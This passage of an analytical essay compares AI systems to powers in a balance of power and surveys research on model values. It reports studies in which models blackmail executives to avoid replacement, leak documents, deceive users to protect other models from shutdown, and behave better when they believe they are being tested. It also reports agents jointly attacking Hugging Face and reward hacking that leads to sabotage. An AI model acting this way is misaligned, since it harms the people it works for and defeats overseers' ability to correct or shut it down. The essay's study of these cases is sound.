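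Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. But small, repeated bargains could be useful. For example, humans might give a system computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Salib and Goldstein argue that the expected value of future trade eventually makes peace worth more than victory.

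They also reason about war much as Slantchev did about the borders of 1815. If war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40 per cent. But the peace need not be generous. If the AI side had a 95 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 76 per cent of the resources from war and humans only 4 per cent, so both sides would do better with a settlement that left humans 5 per cent than by fighting.

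Trade also depends on humans having something to sell. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour should pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she could earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay humans to look after its servers, although it could do the work better itself. But if the system is short of energy, which humans also need, it may do better to take the energy and let them starve.

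Salib and Goldstein admit that rights would not restrain a system powerful enough to attack at almost no cost. They want to keep people strong enough that no system reaches this point. Among other things, they suggest an emergency mechanism that would cripple advanced chip production, which would hurt AI systems much more than people. They compare this to the nuclear forces that let each Cold War superpower retaliate after an attack. They are trying to keep humans as members of the balance of power, whereas Hanson is looking for a way for humans to be safe outside it.

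Salib and Goldstein are closer than Hanson to Kissinger's theory because their proposal gives both sides a reason to accept a common framework. The proposal also addresses Kissinger's problem of the revolutionary power that nothing can reassure. An AI system that expects people to switch it off is in much the same position. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a simple right not to be switched off would reassure it, because people could not credibly promise to respect the right as the system grew more capable. Profitable trade might reassure it, since people would lose by ending the trade.

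Even then, peace would not be certain. In their model, each side prefers to trade if it expects the other to trade, and to attack if it expects an attack. They think early legal rights would help by showing that people intend to cooperate. They reject the realist view that law matters little without a government above the parties, because the companies, judges and police who would deal with AI systems already live under one. But the model mostly treats AI systems as a single party facing humanity. They acknowledge that the incentives could collapse if AI systems could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, so they would deny them a right to reproduce.

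### Standards that outlast the systems

Morgenthau thought the moral consensus decayed when one kind of ruler replaced another, a change that took generations. Developers replace AI systems within months, so premise 5 would have to hold through much faster turnover.

Wentworth halved his estimate to about 5 per cent when he considered the long run. His method would be too unreliable to use again on each more capable system, so the first aligned system would have to help align the next ones. Its successors might pursue human values if it really did so itself, but if it had only learned to look as though it did, it might build a successor better at deceiving people, and nobody would have a sure way to tell the difference.

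The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that an AI system would always have benign values, and that so would every system it created. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson objected that even attempting such a proof would require very strict controls on each new generation. He preferred contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties, and thought history offered many successful examples. But those examples involve generations of people with fairly similar abilities. An older generation cannot enforce such a contract if it has nothing left to offer and no court to appeal to.

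Salib and Goldstein worry that the rights they propose could let a system grow rich enough to stop needing peace. They would therefore forbid AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. Systems might also have to report how they use their computing power. The penalty for a violation would depend on how much it helped the system escape control, even if the violation had not yet caused harm.

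Rules like these are meant to preserve the balance, but the balance can fail even if the systems' standards stay the same. In the illustration, a system facing punishment by the others had reasons to refrain worth 15 and could gain 10 by taking what humans hold. If it later became capable enough to gain 20, and nothing else changed, it would no longer refrain.

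## How far do AI systems share values with people and with each other?

The argument for restraint among AI systems depends on the systems sharing standards of conduct, and on those standards covering humans. Researchers can look for both in today's language models, which learn to predict and produce text from large amounts of mostly human-written text. Several groups have put the same moral questions to many models and to people. Some found the models almost identical to one another and to the average person, while others found clear differences. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how the groups measured.

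### Why models might resemble people and one another

Developers train their models on much of the same human text, so the models learn from the same moral vocabulary and arguments. They then give the models similar alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour toward what its developer wants. Both kinds of training should make models resemble people and each other. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that developers also increasingly train new models on text that other models produced. This could spread quirks that don't come from human writing.

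Some of the resemblance seems to come from the human-written text on which models are trained. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven models from four families, each before and after alignment training. They used moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, to divide moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They found separate signals for the five concerns in the models, arranged much as people's judgments would suggest. The signals were present before alignment training, which changed only some of them. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a signal, the model's moral answers shifted in the expected direction.

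Models' writing follows a similar pattern. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that models have a latent tendency to produce the same few answers before alignment training, which reveals and amplifies it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models from different developers often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the earlier paper compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests. Any two replies to "Write a metaphor involving time" will have something in common because they answer the same request. After they allowed for this, some of the similarity remained, but much of it disappeared.

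### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a strange way for one model to influence another, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction or the word "cat", but when the experimenters ask for its favourite animal, it often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in a small open model, Qwen 2.5.

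Whether the student became more like the teacher largely depended on the two sharing a base model. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. A training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to make the student more like the teacher in other ways, but only if the two models started with the same internal settings.

Later experiments show that this limit is real but not absolute. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two student models were trained on the same one million number sequences, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while the student from Meta's Llama family did so in only a few per cent. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Among students whose preference for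 the target animal exceeded that of every untreated student, the typical gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, about 10 points when they were the same OLMo model, and 2.5 points when they came from different families. Far fewer students in the cross-family pairs showed any clear gain.

The effect is also easily disrupted. Nief and colleagues eliminated it by changing the opening instructions between training and testing, or by retraining the whole model instead of adding a small trainable component. Tang and colleagues did produce it with full retraining, but in a much smaller model. Traits that do pass on can last. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* tracks one through ten generations of students. The original models expressed it in every answer, the first students in 56 per cent of answers and the tenth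 generation in 21 per cent.

Hidden traits are therefore more likely to spread among one developer's models than between rivals' models. Several systems built from one base model may share the same faults, so counting them as separate powers in a balance may overstate their independence. Rivals' models can still influence one another through ordinary written text. Tang and colleagues report that such text carried preferences between model families in two other studies.

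### Three thousand situations from Reddit

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest agreement between models. The researchers took 3,000 Reddit posts describing problems with work, money, education, relationships or everyday ethics. They classified possible responses by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Two models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, each wrote one action per value for every post. The researchers arranged each post's twenty actions into five questions with four options each, for 15,000 questions in all.

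In one post, a parent complains that an ex-partner plans to take their three-year-old son to a new girlfriend's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. The parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The options are to insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about the agreement, focus on the child's enjoyment, or remind the ex-partner of the family's traditions and values.

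Five models from US companies and five from Chinese companies answered the questions, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Each model's value profile lists how often it chose each of the ten values. The models also rated how well each of the 40 short descriptions in a standard questionnaire fitted them. For comparison, the researchers recruited 55 US-born residents of the United States and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. These participants completed the questionnaire and about 110 of the Reddit questions.

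The researchers compared profiles by correlation. A correlation of 1 means two profiles rise and fall together, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is high wherever the other is low.

| Profiles compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two models, Reddit questions | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Two models, questionnaire | Above 0.85, except for pairs with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.70 on average) |
| Two people | −0.79 to 0.98 |
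| Average model and average person, Reddit questions | 0.99 |
| Average model and average person, questionnaire | 0.91 |
| Self-reported and enacted values, models | 0.32 |
| Self-reported and enacted values, people | 0.41 |

On the Reddit questions, any two models agreed more closely than any two of the people did, whether the models were American or Chinese. On the questionnaire, the models favoured self-direction, universalism and benevolence over power, achievement and tradition, and their profiles were nearly the same in Chinese translation as in the English original. If these results can be taken at face value, rival systems in the two countries already have as much in common as Morgenthau's princes did, and probably more.

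Huang and colleagues use "enacted" values to mean the values behind the options that a person or model chose. The low correlations in the last two rows mean that a model's reported values poorly predict even its choices in another questionnaire, though people were only slightly more consistent.

In a second experiment, four of the models had to pick the action that best matched a named value, and they were right 89 per cent of the time on average. They did somewhat worse when told to answer as a person who held that value. The largest drop was 6.6 per cent, for Gemini on the value of achievement. This fits the distinction between knowing a value and holding it, though playing a character who holds a value is different from holding it.

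### What a correlation of 0.99 can hide

Models wrote the options, and some options may have been better advice than others. Proposing a meeting is a sensible answer to the parent in the example, and few advisers would appeal to family traditions. If the options for benevolence were usually sensible and those for power usually were not, any competent adviser would produce much the same profile whatever its own values. This would explain why the models agreed with one another and with the average person, and why the choices had so little to do with the questionnaire. Huang and colleagues checked that models did not favour options written by GPT-4o over those written by Qwen, but this does not show that the options for different values were equally attractive.

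People differed widely even though they chose from the same kinds of options, which counts against this explanation. But some of those differences are noise. Each value appears in four questions out of ten, so a person who answers 107 questions has about 43 chances to choose it. With that few chances, the researchers calculate, the margin of error on how often the person chooses the value can be as large as 15 percentage points. A model that answers all 15,000 questions has 6,000 chances, which reduces the maximum margin to about 1.3 points.

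If all people and models had the same true profile, and the rates for the ten values typically differed from their average by 10 points, sampling error alone would reduce the correlation between two people to roughly 0.7, while two models would still correlate at more than 0.99. That much noise could hardly produce a correlation of −0.79, so people do differ, but probably by less than the table suggests. A fairer comparison would give each model only 107 questions.

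A profile of ten numbers also doesn't show how a model answered each question. Suppose two questions each offer a choice between benevolence and security. One model chooses benevolence in the first and security in the second, and another model does the reverse. They disagreed both times, but their profiles are identical. Morgenthau distinguished shared words from shared judgments, and shared judgments require agreement on particular cases, which a correlation between profiles cannot establish. Counting how often two models chose the same option in the same question would be a better test.

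A model can also match a group's average without resembling anyone in the group. If half of the group always chooses security and the other half always chooses self-direction, a model that chooses each value half the time will match the average perfectly.

Finally, the models were advising strangers and had nothing to lose, whatever they recommended. Prussia's restraint over Saxony mattered because Prussia wanted Saxony. Agentic tests, in which a model acts instead of answering questions, come closer to that situation.

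### Why other measures find differences

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Kirgis gave 21 models from six developers 116 short scenes of bad behaviour, such as a student copying a classmate's answers or an employee joking with competitors about his company's poor year. The models rated each scene from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and he compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

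Most models judged cruelty, unfairness and violations of liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and were more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity. Models from the same developer tended to judge alike, and OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty. For almost every developer, the larger and newer models were further from the American average than the older ones.

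But Kirgis also found that the models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. A small example with invented ratings shows how both results can be true.

| Act | Average person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Cheating | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Disloyalty | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The correlation between the model's ratings and the person's is exactly 1, because they rise and fall in step. Yet the model is harsher than the person about cruelty and more lenient about disloyalty. Kirgis measured differences of this kind, which a correlation does not capture. His method for comparing developers also picks out the directions in which models differ most, so it will separate them on a chart even if all the differences are small. He calls the findings preliminary because they rest on few questions and one human sample.

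Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured how far people disagree as well as what they think on average. They used 1,618 dilemmas from a part of Reddit where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and 51,776 judgments by commenters. Because models had probably seen many of the original posts in training, the researchers had each post rewritten and kept only those that GPT-4o-mini did not recognise as coming from the site. They then asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the commenters' share.

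The models came close to the commenters when nearly all the commenters agreed. When opinion was almost evenly divided, the best single models were off by about 34 percentage points, because they often gave the same verdict nearly every time. For example, if 55 out of 100 people think an act is acceptable and a model calls it acceptable all 100 times, the model agrees with the majority but overstates the share who find the act acceptable by 45 points.

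The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. Nine of the models' ten most cited values were also among people's ten most cited. But the top ten made up 82 per cent of the models' mentions and only 35 per cent of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22 per cent of the models' mentions and less than 6 per cent of people's.

A crowd of commenters will have more varied opinions than one model answering repeatedly. Russo and colleagues partly dealt with this by pooling the answers of several models, but the average gap fell only from 25 points to 22. Pooling should have helped more if the models differed from one another as much as people do. The result supports Huang and colleagues on how similar models are to one another, but weakens the case that they resemble people. Models share the majority's judgments but lack most of the variety around them, so their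 common standard might do little to protect what people with unusual values care about.

### Newer models and their reasons

Developers have since replaced most of these models, but the same combination appears in some later ones. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 moral questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and several smaller open models. Three people from a pool of five also answered each question. The three leading models matched the human majority 88 to 89 per cent of the time, about as often as the people agreed with each other. The models agreed with one another slightly more often, at 91 per cent.

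When an action was wrong, respondents also had to choose which of ten principles it violated, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises or showing respect. The researchers measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number either chose. If one picks harm and honesty and the other picks harm and justice, the overlap is one third. The average overlap was 0.42 between people, 0.69 between leading models, and 0.35 between people and models. The last figure also covers smaller models.

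Kissinger's kind of legitimacy might require only agreement on the verdict, but parties that agree for different reasons can disagree later. Britain and Russia accepted the borders of 1815 for different reasons, then disagreed over the revolutions of 1820. Similarly, a model that condemns a lie as disrespectful may disagree about a polite lie with a person who condemns lying as a breach of trust. Machidon and colleagues warn, however, that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict.

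*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) tests ten models from nine developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2. It uses the models' thousands of choices between pairs of acts to rate each moral foundation, much as chess players are rated from their games. All ten models ranked sanctity last, while eight ranked authority first and two ranked loyalty first. The preferences were slight. Under the usual chess formula, the average gap in ratings means authority would be chosen over sanctity about 57 per cent of the time.

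Authority's first place in these ratings does not necessarily contradict Kirgis's finding that models are lenient about disobedience. He compared models with people, while these ratings compare one foundation with another and depend on which acts represent each. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but it had them answer surveys as invented people, so its results concern how models portray humans and provide little evidence about the models' own values.

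### Do preferences converge as models improve?

If more capable models agree more, rival systems might acquire common standards without anyone planning it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in 23 models. They listed 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had each model repeatedly choose between two of them.

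From these choices they calculated a score for each outcome, called its utility. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which reflects how much the choices fluctuate. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

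This formula predicted the choices of more capable models better, so their preferences were more consistent. Their utilities were also more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training text causes this convergence, but they did not test whether similar alignment training could explain it instead. Some of the increase in similarity may also come from more capable models answering less randomly. If weak models answer partly at random, two of them will look different even if they have the same underlying preferences.

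Kirgis finds that models move away from the American average as they improve. This is compatible with convergence among models, since they can become more like one another while becoming less like people. In his summary, Kirgis also says that models differ more from each other as they improve, which would conflict with convergence, but his detailed results are mainly about how far models are from people.

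For humans, the content of the values that models share matters more than the fact that they share them. The results of Mazeika and colleagues are mixed on this point. More capable models were generally more averse to outcomes that gave an AI system coercive power, but also more averse to having their own preferences changed. The researchers also calculated how much of one thing a model would give up for another, and GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives and that its own wellbeing counted for more than a middle-class American's. If all the systems in a balance of power ranked AI wellbeing above human wellbeing, their shared standard could leave humans unprotected, as the standard shared by European states left Poland unprotected.

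### How stable are the answers?

All these studies assume that a model's values are steady enough to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five leading models with 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for a number instead of the option's text. These trivial changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, models compared job applicants' cover letters, and their apparent preferences shifted when the researchers asked for an explanation or changed the rating scale.

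The values a model expresses can also depend on the length of its answer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) studied five small open models and found only a weak correlation between the values behind the models' short answers and those they put first in longer arguments. Alignment training made the models modestly more consistent.

Huang and colleagues' profiles were more stable. Rewording the instructions five ways changed the scores by about 9 per cent on the questionnaire but only 2.5 per cent on the Reddit questions. But every version offered four prewritten options, so the test did not cover the larger format changes made by Khan and colleagues and by Nair and Wang.

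It is also unclear which people the models resemble. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as someone from a particular country, the models' answers differed from real people's answers much more than people's answers differed between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) similarly finds that models describe different national cultures as much alike, placing them near the middle of most scales, and that these descriptions differ markedly from survey results. A match with the average of 47 Americans is therefore weak evidence that a model shares the values of humanity.

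Khan and colleagues also repeated the comparison of lives in different countries. When they forced GPT-4o to favour one country or the other, it again showed unequal preferences. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. The earlier ranking may have been an artefact of the forced choice. Alternatively, the forced choice may have exposed a real bias, and the model may have learned to give the approved answer whenever it was available. Actual conflicts do not always offer a neutral option, so the forced answers are still relevant. Khan and colleagues retested only the ranking of countries, and did not check whether GPT-4o would still put its own wellbeing above a person's if it could call them equal.

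## Do shared values restrain what AI systems do?

Survey answers cannot show whether a model keeps to a standard when breaking it would be advantageous. Since 2025 several groups have therefore tested models as agents, which can send emails, run programs and take other actions without a person approving each one.

### Values under pressure

*Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers. The researchers gave each model control of an email account at an invented company and, in most versions, a goal such as promoting American industry. The model then read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the man responsible was having an affair. Nobody suggested blackmail to the model. An earlier test of Anthropic's own model, Claude, had ended in blackmail, as Willison recounts in a blog post about the study, also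 titled *Agentic Misalignment*, and Anthropic wanted to know whether other developers' models would also resort to it.

In one version of a test of whether AI models would resort to blackmail, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Almost all of these models would call blackmail wrong if asked about it in the abstract. Some wrote out the moral objection in their reasoning and then sent the threat anyway.

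The researchers also tested the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately. Some models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement even when the new system would pursue the same goal. In another scenario, some leaked confidential documents because the company's plans conflicted with their goal, although they faced no threat of replacement. Explicit instructions not to do such things made them less common but did not stop them.

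The setting was highly artificial. A handful of emails revealed both the affair and the plan to replace the model, which had few other ways to prevent the replacement. A system trained on a lot of fiction might continue such a coincidence as if it were the start of a plot. Anthropic said it had not seen this behaviour when people used Claude for real work (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*).

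When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the models were only playing along with what they took to be a test. A model's stated conclusion may not be what it acted on, but the gap raises the old problem of telling whether restraint comes from fear or principle. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

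Anthropic then tried to train the behaviour out of its models, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why*. One method was to train them on invented dilemmas much like those in the test. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that this brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

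Another method used conversations in which the model gave advice on a difficult ethical problem instead of facing one itself. This produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have learned which acts were forbidden in familiar cases without fully learning the standard that forbade them.

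Newer models have failed in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while working as agents. These are case studies, so they show that such failures still happen but not how often. In the whistleblower case, the model may have acted on a moral conviction. Kissinger worried about righteousness as well as wickedness, and a model that overrides its instructions because it is sure it is right could be as hard to restrain as one with no scruples.

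Evidence from ordinary use is less alarming but harder to interpret. Rogelberg reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 cases, about one in 260, in which a system acted against the user's intentions or did something deceptive or covert. That is far below the blackmail rates, but most everyday requests give a model no reason to break a rule. Calculating how often models break rules when they have a reason to would require a count of the requests that gave them one.

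### Do models favour one another over people?

A model could keep its standards under pressure and still apply them unequally. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models prefer items described by a model to items described by a person. The researchers collected advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, all written by people, and had models write a second version of each. A model, sometimes the one that wrote the second version, then saw both and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy.

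Both descriptions in a pair referred to the same item, so the choice depended on the writing. The AI versions might have been better, so the researchers also asked people to choose, but didn't tell them who had written each description.

| Item | Writer of the AI version | Models choosing the AI version | People choosing the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
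| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

People also preferred GPT-4's versions of the papers and films, so some of the models' preference for them may reflect quality. Quality explains the product results less well, because models strongly favoured descriptions that most people did not prefer.

The human comparison is weak because only 13 research assistants took part, with six judging each kind of item. If the six were weighted equally, one of them choosing the AI version 30 percentage points more often would have raised the average by five points. A shift of that size could explain much of the 12-point gap on films, but little of the 53-point gap on products.

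Some models' tendency to choose whichever text came first may also hide part of their preference for the AI version. GPT-4 chose the first text for 73 per cent of the film pairs. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, but this does not fully solve the problem. If a model picks the first text 80 per cent of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI version in 90 per cent of the remaining cases, it will choose the AI version in only 58 per cent of cases overall (half of 80, plus 90 per cent of 20).

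Laurito and colleagues call the result an implicit bias against humans, but they did not test whether the models recognised the AI text as AI-written. The models may just favour a certain style. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studies a related tendency of models to favour their own writing when both applicants and employers use them. A model that favours only its own text also disadvantages rival models, which is different from AI systems favouring one another over people.

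The motive makes little difference to the person who loses the job or the sale. Laurito and colleagues expect a "gate tax", in which people must pay for a good model to write for them or accept worse treatment. They also consider a future in which AI agents trade mostly with one another and gradually push people out of markets. A preference for a style of prose could then create the clear division between humans and AI systems that Grace thought would weaken a common law.

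The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones showed less of one kind of favouritism in Anthropic's own test, which hugobowne summarises in *Section 4b*. The test measured whether Claude rates a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Laurito and colleagues used unlabelled prose, so a model that isn't swayed by the label in Anthropic's test could still prefer AI writing.

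Some models also act to protect other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports tests of eight leading models from US and Chinese developers, where completing the assigned task would cause another model to be shut down. All eight sometimes protected the other model without being told to, by deceiving the user or interfering with the shutdown. They did this even when they recognised the other model as uncooperative, but more often when it had cooperated with them.

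According to Rogelberg, the researchers think the models may be copying the way people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. They also mention "something resembling AI solidarity". Either of the first two explanations would weaken the hope that human values will make AI systems safe, because a human value, protecting a companion from harm, would have led models to deceive the people they were working for. People would be safer with models that shared this value only if the models also gave enough weight to people's need to switch systems off.

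### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately in a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and that many knew the attack was outside their task.

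The other 500 seem to have been mostly uninvolved and not to have objected. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 533 agents that had been active on the shared message board for some hours when the attack began. Over 90 per cent of them joined in, so at most about 50 were there and stayed out. METR describes one that refused outright because it considered the activity malicious. Others expressed doubts or limited what they did, but doubts rarely changed an agent's conduct much. A handful considered alerting people, but none did.

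The agents treated one another very differently from Hugging Face, the company they attacked. They shared discoveries that didn't raise their own scores, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. One agent was reluctant to give up its remaining chance of success but apparently decided to do so, citing fairness and the benefit to the others. It used moral language only about its peers. Hugging Face was in roughly the position of Poland in 1772, when Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed among themselves to take parts of its territory.

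One incident in a test can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would happen. This test also made an attack more likely than ordinary work would, because the agents were assigned to exploit weaknesses in software and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were operating under reduced safeguards and that one internal research model was mainly responsible. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a forum post about the findings, argues that the impossible tasks were a significant cause.

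If most of the 700 agents were copies of one model, their agreement is closer to one decision repeated many times than to 700 separate decisions. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether rival developers' systems would cooperate in the same way. It is better evidence that copies of one system may behave as a single power, even when their developer has tried to keep them apart.

The investigation had limits too. OpenAI chose the period it covered, and to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, METR had to rely heavily on AI models, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models in the test. Other commenters on the forum post complain that OpenAI could remove material from the report before publication, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was redacted unless the report notes otherwise.

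### Can training change a model's values?

A model that behaves well may stop doing so after further training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. When asked open questions on other subjects, the trained model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised tyrants. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none.

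A comparison group helps explain this. The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was the same, the first copy's misalignment seems to have come from what its examples implied about the assistant, which was that it was harming people who trusted it.

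*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the same narrow training produced much more misalignment on some questions than on others. A few spot checks could therefore miss the questions on which a model's standards had changed most. Signals inside the model before the narrow training partly predicted which questions these would be. The team also varied the pace of learning, but found no way to teach the model the narrow task equally well with less misalignment.

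Developers can often reverse the change. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that an internal signal associated with a "toxic" character became stronger in the misaligned models. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored its normal answers. But a standard is not very firmly fixed if a few thousand examples can damage it and a few hundred can restore it.

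The repair may also be incomplete. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic describe training a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and also became willing to deceive and sabotage. After ordinary alignment training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Talking to the model would not have revealed the remaining misbehavior.

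More recent work is encouraging. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents could find training methods and data to repair other models. The agents reduced all ten kinds of failure they worked on, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards, while largely preserving the models' abilities. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used, in simulated conversations of several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

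For deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), the full paper, defines the gap as the distance between a model's starting score and a perfect one. If a model started at 60 out of 100, closing 85 per cent of the gap would raise its score to 94, and closing 20 per cent would raise it to 68.

This is good evidence that developers can correct failures they know how to measure, but weaker evidence about failures that no test covers. Sonnet 4.5 had already shown how large that difference can be. In an earlier project, Anthropic found that its automated researchers sometimes gamed their scoring in ways nobody had expected. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents under pressure to produce good results will tend to make the mistakes human reviewers are least likely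 to catch. Agents with similar training may also make the same mistakes, so having one check another would help less than it seems.

Developers also assess each new model as a whole. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, says the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties". According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of models released before Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview shows that risk can grow even as behaviour improves. Anthropic described it as its best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk, according to hugobowne's *Section 4a*. If a model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises by half.

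These are a company's judgements of its own products. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* finds the card for the model before Opus 5 thorough and candid, but argues that some of the card's reassuring conclusions go beyond its evidence. The paper does not claim that the model is unsafe.

The assessments are still better evidence of how current Claude models behave than the 2025 blackmail rates are. They also show how much depends on the developer, which has to train and check these standards again for each new model. European rulers could not rewrite one another's consciences, but a developer, or anyone else able to retrain a model, can strengthen or weaken its standards.

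### Conscience, disapproval and law

Morgenthau distinguished three penalties for breaking a rule: remorse, the disapproval of others, and punishment by law. Each has at most a partial counterpart among AI systems.

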